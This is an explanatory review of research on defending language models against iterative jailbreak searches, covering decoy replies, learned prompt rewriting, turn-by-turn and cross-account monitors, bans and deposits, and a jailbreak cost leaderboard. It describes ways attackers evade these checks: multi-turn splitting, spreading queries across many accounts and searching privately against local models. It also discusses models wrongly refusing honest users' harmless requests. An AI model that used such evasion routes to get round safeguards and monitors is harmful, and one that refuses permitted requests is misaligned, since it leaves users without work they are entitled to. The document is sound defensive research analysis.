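Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on 100 HarmBench requests with four attacks. PAIR, TAP and DAGR rewrite single requests, while X-Teaming works through whole conversations. The table shows attack success rates for the most weakly and most strongly defended of three of their targets.

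| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B alone | With ProAct | GPT-5-mini alone | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 59% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| DAGR | 92% | 26% | 32% | 3% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 52% | 54% | 29% |

ProAct was least effective against X-Teaming, probably because it acts only after the target refuses, and a gradual conversation can reach its goal without triggering a refusal. On another set of requests, ProAct reduced X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B only from 97% to 78%.

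Zhao and colleagues argue that ProAct also makes ordinary filters more useful. A filter that only blocks must catch every dangerous turn of a long attack, but with ProAct one catch can be enough, because the decoy ends the search. Their results support this for X-Teaming, which on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 14% of HarmBench requests against an output filter, 13% against ProAct and 1% against both. DAGR, however, succeeded more often against the combination (39%) than against ProAct alone (31%).

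### How long the deception lasts

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was both the attacker's judge and the judge ProAct used to test its decoys. The two judges had different instructions, but a decoy that fools the model under one set of instructions will probably fool it under the other.

A separate test suggests that using a stronger judge doesn't solve the attacker's problem. Zhao and colleagues had two models rate 100 decoys from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full compliance). The average rating was 4.80 from GPT-4.1 mini and 4.52 from GPT-5. GPT-5 did better when ProAct could use only one kind of encoding. For one of these encodings, 59% of decoys got past GPT-5, compared with 84% for the smallest judge. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a judge that can run code could decode the text and find nothing there.

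It is also unclear how the study counts successes. Zhao and colleagues take them from the attack programs' own reports, but a program fooled by a decoy should report a success. They presumably excluded these false successes, since they attribute an average of 69% of successful defences in one set of tests to fooled judges. If so, the low success rates mean that many attacks stopped at a worthless reply, and a person who read that reply could have restarted the attack.

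Decoys can still slow down an attacker who knows about them. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds, the other 99 get decoys, and the attacker's judge accepts 90% of the decoys. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has ten real successes mixed with 891 decoys, and has to read about 82 replies to find the first real one. If the target sent plain refusals instead and the judge wrongly accepted 1% of them, the attacker would have to read about two. The advantage disappears if the attacker can train a judge to recognize decoys, because a recognized decoy gives the attacker the same information as a refusal. ProAct would then have to keep changing the style of its decoys.

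Zhao and colleagues also claim that ordinary refusals help attackers. They cite a test in which PAIR's cumulative success rate against an input filter rose from 12% at the first step to 100% at the fifth. But the test appears to include only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the rate had to end at 100%, and it would have risen even with blind retries.

### What honest users receive

ProAct left two models' scores unchanged on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. This is weak evidence that ProAct does no harm, because models rarely refuse IFEval's harmless instructions, and the users at risk are those whose harmless requests a model refuses by mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. ProAct needs a test of whether models answer harmless requests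 rather than refuse them.

Mistaken refusals can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, ProAct would send 95 decoys to attackers and about 500, or 84% of the total, to honest users.

In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave describes asking Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments. The system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. That is annoying, but he knew what had happened and could still ask the other model. A ProAct user would get a string of symbols presented as the answer. They might waste time trying to decode it, or conclude that the model had given them something dangerous. They would have no reason to appeal, because they wouldn't know that the model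 had refused.

A decoy in plain language could be worse, because a false procedure that is useless to a weapon maker might still hurt someone who asked how to store a chemical safely and followed it. Decoys would also mislead outside testers, whose judges would record each one as a safety failure and make the product look far less safe than it is.

A company could reduce these drawbacks by sending decoys only to accounts that have already made many suspicious requests. To do this, it has to track what each account does.

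### The trail of a long search

Most attempts in a search fail, and a good classifier flags many of the failures. The attempts also resemble one another, because each is a revision of an earlier one. An honest user may rephrase a refused request once or twice, but is unlikely to send hundreds of similar versions.

Companies can use this trail to enforce rate limits, which restrict how many queries an account can send in a given time, and to ban accounts that collect too many flags. They can also use account-level monitoring to look for patterns over a longer period or across accounts, such as a group of new accounts that all send variations of the same text.

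Suppose a search produces 300,000 flagged queries and the company bans an account after ten flags. The attacker then needs

300,000 / 10 = 30,000 accounts

The AISI searches that used only a flag took more than twice as many queries, on accounts that were exempt from bans.

After a ban, the attacker can continue from a new account with the best candidate so far, which works just as well there, so the ban only forces the attacker to replace the account. If accounts are free and easy to open, 30,000 of them may be little more than a nuisance. If each requires a $20 deposit that the attacker loses when the company closes the account, 30,000 accounts cost $600,000.

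Gleave favours a minimum deposit for this reason. He thinks bans are weak at present because attackers can buy replacement accounts from resellers. He points out that Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one. A deposit raises the price of an account without requiring honest customers to prove who they are, though it would exclude some people who can't pay.

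Rate limits have a similar weakness. If a limit makes a search take two years on one account, an attacker with a hundred accounts could finish it in about a week.

A stricter ban would force attackers to use more accounts but would also catch more honest customers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, independently each time, and ten flags lead to a ban. A person who sends 1,000 requests a month gets one flag on average and has about a one-in-nine-million chance of getting at least ten. A business that sends 10,000 gets ten on average and has a 54% chance of a ban. The company therefore has to allow large customers more flags, or judge them by the share of their requests that it flags. Attackers who gain control of a large customer's account can then make many more attempts before the company acts.

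### Learning from refused queries

A defence can also learn from an attacker's successive queries without knowing who sent them. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a system in which a small model rewrites every request before the target model sees it. The rewriting aims to make harmful requests easier to refuse and harmless ones easier to answer. Whenever the target refuses, the system treats the request as harmful and trains the small model to prompt a firmer refusal next time. When an attacker slightly revises a refused request and tries again, the defence has therefore already been trained on the original.

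Because the revisions are so similar, this training could push the small model too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues split each training update g into a part that repeats the direction of earlier updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. They then shrink the repeated part:

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

They set λ to 0.01, which removes 99% of the repetition. Without this correction, attacks on one target succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

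The table shows PAIR's success rate against three targets, as graded by Llama Guard.

| Target model | No defence | Rewriting without updates | Rewriting with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 61% | 31% |

Between a third and a half of the improvement came from the updates. They also helped against the other four iterative attacks in the study. The attacks ran against the defence as it changed, which makes the test more realistic than replaying old jailbreaks. On harmless questions, the targets' answers were slightly closer to reference answers than with no defence, though the updates slightly reduced that gain.

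The updates apply to all users, so an attacker can't escape them by changing accounts, but the refusals one person receives also affect everyone else. If the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the system learns to refuse similar questions more firmly, and a malicious user could cause such refusals deliberately. Kaneko and colleagues mixed harmless requests with attacks but didn't test this kind of sabotage. They acknowledge that the defence might fail against new types of attack and that constant retraining requires more computation.

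### Watching a single conversation

An August 2026 audit found that a monitor can miss most successful attacks even when it reads the whole conversation. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on open models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. One was a monitor that adds up evidence after each turn:

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i)

Here ℓ_i is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation, and negative otherwise. The monitor stops the conversation when the total G reaches a threshold. If each suspicious turn adds 1, each ordinary turn subtracts 0.5 and the threshold is 3, three suspicious turns in a row are enough to stop the conversation. G never rises above zero if every turn looks ordinary.

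The attacks split a harmful goal into four turns that each looked fairly innocent. They succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful ones. Pratap and colleagues chose the monitor's rule for adding up evidence themselves, because the published design they were testing doesn't specify one. Their rule is close to the best possible when attacks produce a steady stream of suspicious turns, which these attacks did not.

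The result is weak evidence about how well monitoring works against a long automated search. The attackers used prepared conversations and didn't revise them after failures, so there was no series of flagged attempts for a monitor to add up. A search that triggers the classifier hundreds of times would quickly push the total over the threshold. The 12% may also be too low, because Llama Guard 3 decided which attacks had succeeded, and Schwinn and colleagues found this judge barely better than chance on difficult replies. People checked some of its labels in the audit, but if many of the "successful" attacks produced nothing harmful, the monitor was correct not to flag them.

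The audit shows that a running total can strengthen weak evidence but can't create evidence from turns that look innocent. An attacker who finds a working four-turn conversation in private can also use it on the product without having failed there first.

### Watching many accounts

An attacker can also spread a search across so many accounts that none looks unusual. The best recent evidence comes from the related problem of model copying, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers to many questions. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026) studies this problem.

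The study cites reports from Anthropic of an operation that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy a model, and of others that used 5,380 and more than 3,500. The 30,000 accounts in the hypothetical search are not far beyond what some groups have managed. However, questions sent to copy a model usually look harmless, so each account can last a long time. An attacker who loses an account after every ten flags needs a constant supply of new ones, and a company might notice the turnover.

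Khilar mixed simulated copying campaigns into real chatbot conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, no more per account than an ordinary user sends. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost no campaigns. Monitors that searched for groups of accounts moving towards the same topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When half of each account's queries were ordinary text, the best group monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, and two others caught none.

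These figures come from small populations, in which the campaign controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts. When its share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that detected campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. When a campaign grew slowly, its traffic also became part of the monitor's baseline for normal traffic, which cut the best monitor's detection rate from 98% to 32%.

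Khilar also proves a limit that applies to any monitor that uses only the content of queries. Suppose a group of honest users behaves exactly like the attackers in a fraction π of weeks. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a fraction α of weeks, it can catch the attackers in at most

α / π

of the weeks in which they are active. With a 1% limit on false alarms and such an honest group in 20% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 5%. In the experiments, a few accounts that were harmlessly running a standard mathematics test set off one monitor about as often as real copying did.

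For jailbreaks, the honest group is safety researchers, who run the same kinds of search as attackers. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account even though they had approval for research. Registering researchers' accounts in advance would remove some of this overlap. The limit also stops applying once a company has other evidence, such as payment details. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found nearly all the rest, although the test assumed that the campaign's size was known.

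A jailbreak search should be somewhat easier to detect than copying, because the safety classifier flags many of its queries before any group monitor checks them. None of these studies measured how much this helps.

### Searches that leave no trail

All of these measures work only on queries that reach the company's servers. Pratap and colleagues note that models people run on their own machines lack the moderation and abuse detection of hosted services. If an attacker searches against such a model with a private oracle, the company cannot count flags, ban accounts or compare queries.

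The company sees only the queries the attacker finally tries on its product. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack needed 40 queries per harmful request. Even if the company flagged every query and banned each account after ten flags, the attacker would need only four accounts, compared with 30,000 for the hypothetical search on the product itself.

Monitoring therefore gives attackers a strong reason to search for attacks in private. This still helps the defender, because attacks developed elsewhere often fail on the real system. McKenzie and colleagues' attacks, for example, failed on about two thirds of requests.

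### The price of a jailbreak in 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI began publishing estimates of how much it costs to break the safeguards of leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them assembled at random and 500 by an experienced red-teamer. They then looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

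| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound, not what anyone paid to break these models. A thousand failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so a longer search might have found a successful attack.

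The automated graders in these tests produced few false positives but missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes, so a perfect jailbreak might score only 67% and not count as universal. Gleave attributes the strength of Grok and Gemini in biology mainly to their developers' early focus on that area, but some of it may come from the graders' errors. Very detailed harmful replies are probably easier to recognize than borderline ones, so missed successes should lower the best jailbreaks' scores less than this calculation suggests.

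The leaderboard leaves out attacks that revise their attempts after seeing the target's responses, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. So it measures only blind search, with a private judge to identify the successes. A guided search might cost much less than $14,000, or might succeed where blind search can't. Gleave says a determined expert can break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks.

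Timm and colleagues also propose a Minimal Standard for safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack from a specified collection can reliably get detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They chose attacks that some developers already stop, so a model that fails lacks protection that some competitors have. Passing proves much less, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The recommended defences include filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, but none that work at the account level.

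Newer models show why the number of attempts matters. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt at chemical misuse breaks a model's safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 13% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra within ten attempts and a 51% chance within 50. A ban after ten failures would therefore greatly reduce the chance of success for an attacker with one account. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

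FAR.AI's prices cover the use of the models, not replacement accounts. The random search found an average of one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 per 16 attacks. The first round of testing tried each attack on 40 requests, so that round took about 640 queries per jailbreak found. If Grok's provider had flagged every query, banned each account after ten flags and kept a $20 deposit each time, the attacker would have needed 64 accounts, costing about $1,300, more than 20 times the published price.
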